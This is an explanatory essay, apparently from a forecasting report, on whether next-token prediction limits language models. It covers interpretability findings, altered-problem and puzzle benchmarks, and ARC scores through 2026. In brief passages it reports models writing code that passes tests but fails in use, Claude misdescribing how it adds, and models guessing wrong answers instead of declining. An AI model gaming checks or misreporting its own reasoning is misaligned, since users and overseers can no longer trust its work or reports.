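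The errors arose because the network stores its map of thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, where their representations overlap. Late in a long journey, the signal for the true position weakens and the network can mistake one intersection for another. This happened often in the tests because destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training journeys. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The strange streets in the drawing were therefore a sign that the network was losing track of its position, even though its map was good.

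The network trained on shortest routes had a much poorer map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations, although it also had a working sense of direction. That sense and some local knowledge were enough to predict shortest routes, so that is mostly what it learned. This is good evidence for a narrower objection, that a model may learn only as much of the world's structure as it needs to predict its training data.

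### Orbits without gravity

A study of planetary orbits gives that narrower objection its best support. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses cannot solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict positions would also learn Newton's law. They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

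They then gave the network a little extra training to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The correct formula is Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law, so the task was possible.

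In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original study had prepared its data. It had cut each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn that neighbouring positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network was given. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two positions, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999).

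Both networks had learned something real about orbits, so neither was limited to surface statistics in the sense the objection depends on. But the one that had found Kepler's ellipses predicted distant positions better, so an objective that rewards only prediction does not favour Newton's law. The researchers got Newton's force by choosing a window of two positions, which they could do because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. This is a problem for anyone who expects prediction on raw data to yield new physics by itself, but less of a problem for language models, whose training text includes Newton's law and thousands of worked examples.

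### Rhymes and sums in Claude

Networks trained on board games and taxi routes are far simpler than commercial chatbots. The most detailed study of a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The team built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to be active for one recognizable concept. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by switching features on or off in the real model.

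Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test using a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The team had expected Claude to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

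A model that outputs one token at a time can plan like this because later steps can use the activations from earlier ones. Training it to predict the next token therefore also improves what it computes at the line break whenever that helps it predict a later word.

Several teams have since looked for the same behaviour in open models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a model where researchers can read the coming rhyme from places where changing the activations changes the rhyme. Only the second kind is evidence that the model uses a plan. By that stricter standard, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the larger Qwen-3 models it tested, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, planned the final rhyme, but it found little sign that they reliably worked backwards from the rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting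 implicit planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. The basic finding has held up, but researchers still dispute how far these models shape a whole line around its ending.

Claude's arithmetic combines rules and memory. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, while another works out that it must end in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The second pathway relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, like the one people learn. The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in other kinds of text, such as a list of academic references, where it helped Claude predict that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 came out in 1995. A program that only matched phrases would have no basis for connecting that reference with 36 + 59. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude described carrying the one, which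 is how people explain addition but not what researchers found inside the model.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. They found planned words in about half of the poems. The study shows that a commercial model can plan and combine facts, but it cannot show how much of the model's everyday work depends on such mechanisms rather than shallower ones.

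### An objective is not a mechanism

The general mistake in the autocomplete argument is to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone solving an equation is thinking about the equation. Alexander adds that, on an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. If a person can learn addition partly by predicting what a teacher will say, then learning by prediction does not show that a network cannot add.

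Knowing that a model predicts the next token is not enough to work out how it does so. Alexander's example is a literal next-token prediction task, in which Claude has to predict where the line breaks fall in fixed-width text. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares that position with the line's length by rotating one curve against another.

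The reply shows that we can't infer a model's mechanism from its training objective, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is a good one. Alexander writes that the inside of an AI "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". That is a separate empirical claim, and the shortest-route network shows that it isn't true in general. The objective also affects behaviour. Anthropic notes that a model in pretraining always has to guess the next word, which encourages it to make things up. Developers then have to train it to decline to answer when it lacks the information.

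*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses the term "Justaism" for dismissing a model as "just" a next-token predictor without saying which critical ability it lacks, or showing that it lacks it. A brain is also "just" cells exchanging chemical signals, but we don't take that as a limit on what people can do. The complaint is fair, since calling a model "just autocomplete" predicts nothing in particular. Critics can make the objection useful by naming the missing ability and a task the model will fail without it. For example, Vafa and colleagues could test the prediction that a model cannot find its way after an unexpected detour.

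Not every reply of this kind works. In The Argument, Piper points out that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, and asks how a machine that only produced the most likely token could do so. A very good predictor would also write surprising text when asked, because that is the most likely text to follow such a request.

### Training on answers that a program can check

For current models, the argument also has a false premise at the start. Developers no longer train them only to predict text. When they use reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, the two stages of training have different objectives:

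- In pretraining, lower the average of −log p(the token that a person actually wrote next).
- On checkable tasks, raise the average of R(answer), where R is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.

Pretraining rewards a model for imitating common human mistakes. Later training on checkable tasks scores those mistakes 0 and scores a correct proof 1, even if the proof is unlike anything in the training data. Any limits from copying human text therefore need not apply after this later stage, at least in fields where a program can recognize a right answer.

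People disagree about how much the second stage contributes. Piper attributes almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see to the work after pretraining, while the reader who objected to the column says almost all the information in a model comes from pretraining. Neither offers a measurement, and they could both be right, since a model may contain a lot of knowledge but use it badly. Reinforcement learning does depend on pretraining for its first successes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, training can make that success more common, but if it never succeeds, every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Developers can get round this by starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones once the model has improved enough to solve them occasionally.

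If training on checkable tasks is what drives progress, critics should expect it to be fastest in mathematics and programming, and slower in work where nobody can write a reliable check, such as managing a team or judging a historical argument. A model may also learn to satisfy the check without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but fails in use. Here too, a high score on the objective does not show how the model achieved it.

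### Compounding errors

LeCun has made a different argument from next-word prediction in public talks, about length instead of understanding. A language model builds its answer one token at a time and cannot take a token back. Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake that ruins the answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens contains no such mistake is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the chance of a correct answer is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. If LeCun is right, long answers are almost certain to go wrong, and a modest reduction in e would only let answers run somewhat longer before they do.

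The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the system never recovers from them. In practice, errors cluster at difficult decisions, and most tokens, such as the second half of a long word, carry almost no risk. A model cannot delete a token, but it can write "that's wrong, because…" and continue from the correction. If it catches and repairs 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate in the example falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without an uncorrected error rises from 0.004% to 90%.

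LeCun's formula fits some of the experiments on small worlds but not others. It is nearly right for the taxi network trained on shortest routes. Those routes averaged about 38 moves, and with a 1% chance of a detour on each move, the chance of meeting none is 0.99³⁸, or 68%. The network completed 69% of its routes, so it seems to have recovered from hardly any detours. The network trained on random wanderings recovered from nearly all of them. Beckmann and colleagues found that it can usually correct a mistake about its position by using its record of recent positions.

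Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast in their orbit models. In a network trained on clean data with continuous coordinates, tiny errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They then added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network had to predict the right next position from slightly wrong ones. The predicted orbits became far more stable, which shows that training can reduce compounding error.

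The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is an extreme case, at 17.4 million lines. A system that could never repair a mistake would need an error rate of about one line in 25 million to have even a 50% chance of writing them all correctly. Claude need not be that reliable, because the Lean checker rejects faulty steps and the system can try others.

Part of LeCun's argument does survive. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a constant failure rate roughly describes how AI agents perform on software tasks of different lengths. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, its success rate falls by half with every further stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

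P(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the quantity that forecasters call the 50% time horizon. For an agent with a half-life of eight hours, the formula gives:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 2.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 12.5% |
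| 40 hours | 3% |

The model is an approximation because some long tasks are easy and some short ones are hard. With such a mix, success should fall more slowly with length than the formula implies. Unlike LeCun's e, the model's failure rate counts only the failures that an agent does not repair, so it falls whenever agents get better at noticing their mistakes. Halving the rate doubles the half-life, and the formula sets no limit on how many times developers can do that.

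Ord's model therefore gives a reason to expect reliable work later than headline results suggest, but no reason to think that long tasks are out of reach. By the formula, to succeed 99% of the time on eight-hour tasks, an agent needs a half-life of about 550 hours, which is 69 times the eight hours it needs to succeed half the time. The half-life would have to double about six times, so the delay depends on how long each doubling takes.

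## Tests that alter familiar problems to expose imitation

When a language model solves a school arithmetic problem, it may have worked out the answer or copied the steps of a similar problem in its training data. The score is the same either way. Researchers therefore change details that should not matter to anyone who knows the method, such as the names or the numbers, and compare scores on the two versions. If the score falls, they infer that the model relied on the familiar wording.

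This inference requires that the altered problem be no harder than the original for someone who uses the general method, and that the altered version not appear in the training data. By Bayes' rule, a lower score favours imitation only if a genuine reasoner would have been less likely than an imitator to produce it.

### School arithmetic with new details

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but is not. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

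| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the stronger models' scores, and o1-mini improved slightly. Smaller models' scores fell, possibly because some of the original questions had leaked into their training data, or possibly by chance. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the original score comes from a sample of only 100 questions, and that the falls are not significant when the statistical test accounts for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with the test's assumptions but accept that the result follows from them.

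GSM-Symbolic also stresses that scores varied across sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B. But chance would produce a spread like that. If a model has a 79% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100), or about 4 points, and the reported figure for Gemma2-9B was 3. The variation is therefore not evidence of any weakness beyond the mistakes already reflected in the model's average score.

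The irrelevant clauses produced much stronger evidence. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Most models did no better after reading eight correctly worked versions of the same question without the distracting clause.

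Some of the other questions are less clear. One asks how much more the loaves in a purchase cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left out the donated items. That reading is defensible, because people usually mention a condition only when it matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test the questions on people, so we don't know how many schoolchildren would make the same mistakes. The kiwi question has also been online since 2024, so a current model that answers it correctly could have memorized the answer.

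### New rules and improbable answers

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. They had GPT-4 and other models add in base 9 (where 27 + 62 = 100), follow a version of Python that numbers lists from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. Control questions checked that a model had understood the new rule. The models often beat chance, but they did consistently worse than under the usual rules. This suggests that they use a general method that relies heavily on familiar cases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably make mistakes in base 9 too, but expected them to do well with enough time. Models in 2023 had little opportunity to use extra time, because developers had not yet trained them to write out long reasoning before answering.

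*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and did far worse with longer numbers. The team broke each calculation into a graph of elementary steps and found that correct answers tended to involve chains of steps that were common in the training data. They also trained GPT-3 on a very large number of short multiplications. It became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on longer ones, although the method is the same. This is good evidence that GPT-3, at least, was matching stored fragments.

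In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues varied how probable the right answer was as a piece of English. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule is equally easy to apply in both cases. Bayes' rule explains the difference:

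P(text | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | text) × P(text)

A perfect decoder gives every wrong text a likelihood of zero, so it can ignore the last factor, how likely the sentence was to begin with. An unreliable decoder is more accurate when it uses that factor, as people are when they read bad handwriting. McCoy's team later found that o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, was much better at such tasks and less affected by how probable the answer was, though it still did better when the answer was probable.

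### Apple's four puzzles

The most widely discussed study of this kind came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that models could not have memorized. They had noticed that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. That suggests the 2024 questions had leaked into training data. They turned to four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

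- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
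- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long written reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. Long reasoning helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limits.

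The number of moves alone did not predict the failures. Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web. They also put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but accuracy did not improve. They concluded that such models may face "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

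### Which criticisms held up

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed most of the collapse on the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One complaint was that the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three people, yet the checking program counted these cases as failures.

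That criticism was correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version, but pointed out that the models they tested had already failed at three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable cases. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models in Apple's study had failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

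The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle can be solved by repeating a simple routine. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is safely across. The result still shows that a model can carry out a long plan when each step is simple.

Lawsen's other main complaint was the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks needs 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, the answer would take about 328,000 tokens, more than five times the 64,000 that Apple allowed, so no model could have passed, however well it reasoned. The revised Apple paper drops every case above 12 disks.

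Length does not explain the failures at eight disks, though. That solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short because they incorrectly estimate how much space they have. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by requesting only a few moves at a time from the current position. Their model still failed at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

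Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and in a small trial nearly all of them succeeded. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But together with Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm does not help, the result indicates that the models know the method and go wrong when they carry out hundreds of steps themselves.

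### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with nine puzzles and several newer models. They again found that performance collapsed suddenly, at points that varied by model. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there, but it solved logic problems far beyond the level at which most other models failed.

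They argue that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, whereas one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. Their own formula for compounding errors undermines this. If each move has a 1% chance of error, the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake falls from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, because the number of moves rises from 31 to 255. A careful person with the same error rate would fail just as abruptly at the same size, so the abruptness is little evidence for either explanation.

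Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more exact account. They argue that tiny errors in how the network attends to earlier tokens add up across a long text, and that the network outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

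a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With an invented noise rate of r = 0.0001, the formula gives:

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

The curve stays close to 100% and then drops steeply, although the model's method has not changed. Raju and Netrapalli compared the full formula with results from about 200,000 prompts across three reasoning models and eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi and one of the problems from *Faith and Fate*. The fit was very good in most cases, but one task did not fit at all. The results show that a collapse in accuracy need not mean that reasoning has broken down. They do not prove that the models reason, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match data for the wrong reasons.

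### Lack of ability or an obstacle to using it

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Someone who loses track while multiplying two long numbers in their head still knows how to multiply. A model may likewise fail because it lacks an ability or because something interferes with an ability it has.

People fail altered problems too. In a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only about one in ten choose correctly, but most people succeed when a rule with the same logic concerns who is old enough to drink beer. Sensitivity to familiar content therefore doesn't prove that a system cannot reason, since most people show it too. The comparison has limits, because people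 who fail the card task usually understand the answer once someone explains it, whereas worked examples did not stop most models from being misled by irrelevant clauses.

Researchers can test whether something is an obstacle for a model by removing it and leaving the rest of the problem unchanged. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review a case from tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate inside. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to recognize that the person would now know what was in it. Other researchers later added a sentence saying that anyone can see through a transparent bag, and many of the errors disappeared. The models could represent the belief but had not worked out what transparency implied.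 A critic can fairly reply that making this inference is part of understanding the story.

Successes can also have more than one explanation. GPT-4 matched people on published tests of this kind, but those tests were probably in its training data. Keller and Eisenmann report that it scored about ten points lower than people on a newly written set. Contamination may therefore have inflated GPT-4's score on the published tests, but it cannot fully explain the score on the new ones.

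Both sides can abuse these explanations. A defender who blames a model's failures on an obstacle has to predict how the model would perform with the obstacle removed, and a critic who attributes its successes to contamination has to predict how it would perform on new questions.

The philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026) that a model which imitates someone thinking aloud, checks the result and tries again is reasoning, even if it lacks common sense and its reasoning is brittle. They think the term "stochastic parrot" suited earlier models but doesn't suit these. For a forecaster, whether to call this reasoning matters less than its brittleness, which determines how often the system will fail at real work.

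### What still goes wrong in late 2026

The clearest recent evidence of a persistent weakness comes from Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. ("OOD", or out of distribution, means unlike the training data.) They generated random logical formulas made of many small terms. The model received the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and had to find the next term. It first had to cancel the effect of all the known terms, so the work grew with their number. A random guess would be right once in 220 tries. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both somewhat behind the best models of December 2026:

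| Known terms | Sol alone | Sol running code | Opus alone | Opus running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors. In another experiment, with two small Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues let the models solve one step with a program, then turned off code execution but left the program in view. Accuracy on the next step fell to about chance, so having the method was not enough to solve it, as with Apple's puzzles.

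This experiment bears on the case that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made for banning tools from their tests. They compared a model that runs code to a student who uses software in a calculus exam, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what the model can do alone. But they also asked how a model that cannot reliably follow steps could be expected to write complex code. In this experiment, models that almost always failed to carry out the steps themselves wrote code that carried them out, for formulas nobody had seen before.

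Models do collapse on long calculations, but most agents can run code, so this gives little reason to expect AGI to arrive late. The collapse would matter more on long tasks that nobody can turn into a program, such as keeping every detail of a complicated legal dispute consistent, but these puzzles do not measure performance on such tasks.

Leading models also still answer questions when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) lists rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

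These rates cover only the questions whose answers a model doesn't know. If a model knew 70% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest, about 18% of its responses would be wrong. That is still too many for work in which nobody checks the facts. But the rates differ almost fifteenfold among models that all began by learning to predict text, so that training does not make a high rate unavoidable. The rate also does not fall steadily as models improve, since Carbon is newer and more capable than Argon but guesses more often.

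## Tests of whether models can solve new kinds of problem

Altering a puzzle usually leaves the method of solution unchanged, so results on altered puzzles are weak evidence of how well a model can find a new method. Many sceptics expect models to fail at this because they think a language model can only recombine the enormous stock of solutions it has absorbed. In their view, recombination is enough for most exam questions and much office work, but not for a problem that no combination of those solutions fits.

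If this objection is right, then as models grow, their scores should rise on problems that resemble the training data and stay near zero on new kinds of problem. This is hard to test, because developers can train on almost any kind of problem once it has become a well-known test.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. (Chollet, then at Google, later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests described below.) Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably have learned many other things instead. A chess program's developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by writing knowledge of the game into the program or giving it millions of games to practise on.

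Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes to the measure in proportion to

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knows about the task, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the system must still work out after practice. If two programs learn a new game equally well, but one needs 20 rounds of practice and the other 20 million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

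The exact version of the formula uses the lengths of the shortest computer programs, which no algorithm can calculate in general. Chollet's practical substitute is a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it. The rules draw on knowledge that some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist, that agents pursue goals, and how to count small numbers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone can measure generalization at all.

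The puzzles limit how much a system can practise during the test, but not what a language model has learned beforehand, which may include thousands of similar puzzles.

### Coloured grids and the limits of pretraining

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule, such as keeping only the largest shape and reflecting it, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds on average.

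The test was meant to resist memorization, and for five years larger models made little progress on it. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had.

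The result contradicted both the critics who expected language models to keep failing and a simple trend forecast. A straight line through the scores for 2020 and 2024 would not have reached 85% until 2088.

The narrower prediction, that pretraining alone would not solve the puzzles, held up much better. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, reports that models that didn't reason before answering still did poorly on the first version. Even GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025, after o3's result, scored only about 10%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. By contrast, o3 had extra training that taught it to reason at length before answering. It had also trained on the public ARC puzzles, though not on the ones used to score it.

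ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the earlier test's grids but used puzzles that combined several rules or applied them in sequence. People took about five minutes per puzzle. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3%, and some sceptics cited this as evidence against near-term AGI.

The score soon rose, and costs fell. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, at $2.20 a puzzle. According to IntuitionLabs, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 83.3% in March 2026. ARC Prize also runs a contest in which programs must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

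### How far developers bought the scores

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles. Developers could produce millions of examples by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check its answers and learn from the successful reasoning. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". Chollet called the tactic "preemptive brute forcing" in remarks to Fast Company, reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*.

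The colours show that Gemini had seen ARC data, but not how much its score depended on that data. A better indication comes from the 2026 contest, where a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The network is far too small to be a capable general model, yet its score is close to Opus 4.5's a year earlier. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is rough, but specialized training can clearly produce a good deal of skill at this format.

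### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games used for official scores are private, and the designers made them unlike the public ones so that training on imitations of the public games would help less.

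The scoring rewards learning from few moves. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and the score for each game is capped at 100%.

The best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch. The foundation contrasted this with people, who "can solve 100% of the environments". Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level, so an average person may not be able to solve them all. The squaring also makes a rise in the score look larger than the underlying improvement. A model that already finished every level, but slowly, could go from 4% to 100% just by using a fifth as many actions.

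Still, the scores rose fast. By July the best verified result was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. OpenAI was puzzled that such a capable model did so badly, and in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) it traced much of the problem to the model's memory. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and let the model condense its long history, the score tripled.

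ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and an adapted one that also keeps its private reasoning, through a feature that OpenAI built for ordinary use. These are the results for OpenAI's strongest models:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
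| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted score is the better evidence on whether the model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the adapter gives no hints about the games and the people who set the human standard could also remember what they had just been thinking. The standard score shows how much the model depends on that memory, and it allows a fair comparison between companies. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%. A sceptic who quotes only 70.3% and an enthusiast who quotes only 100% both leave out something important, but both figures are far above zero.

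The designers had predicted that AI systems, even when they solved a game, would need to explore much more than people do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this prediction was wrong. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact notes on each game, with symbols for the objects and rules it had discovered.

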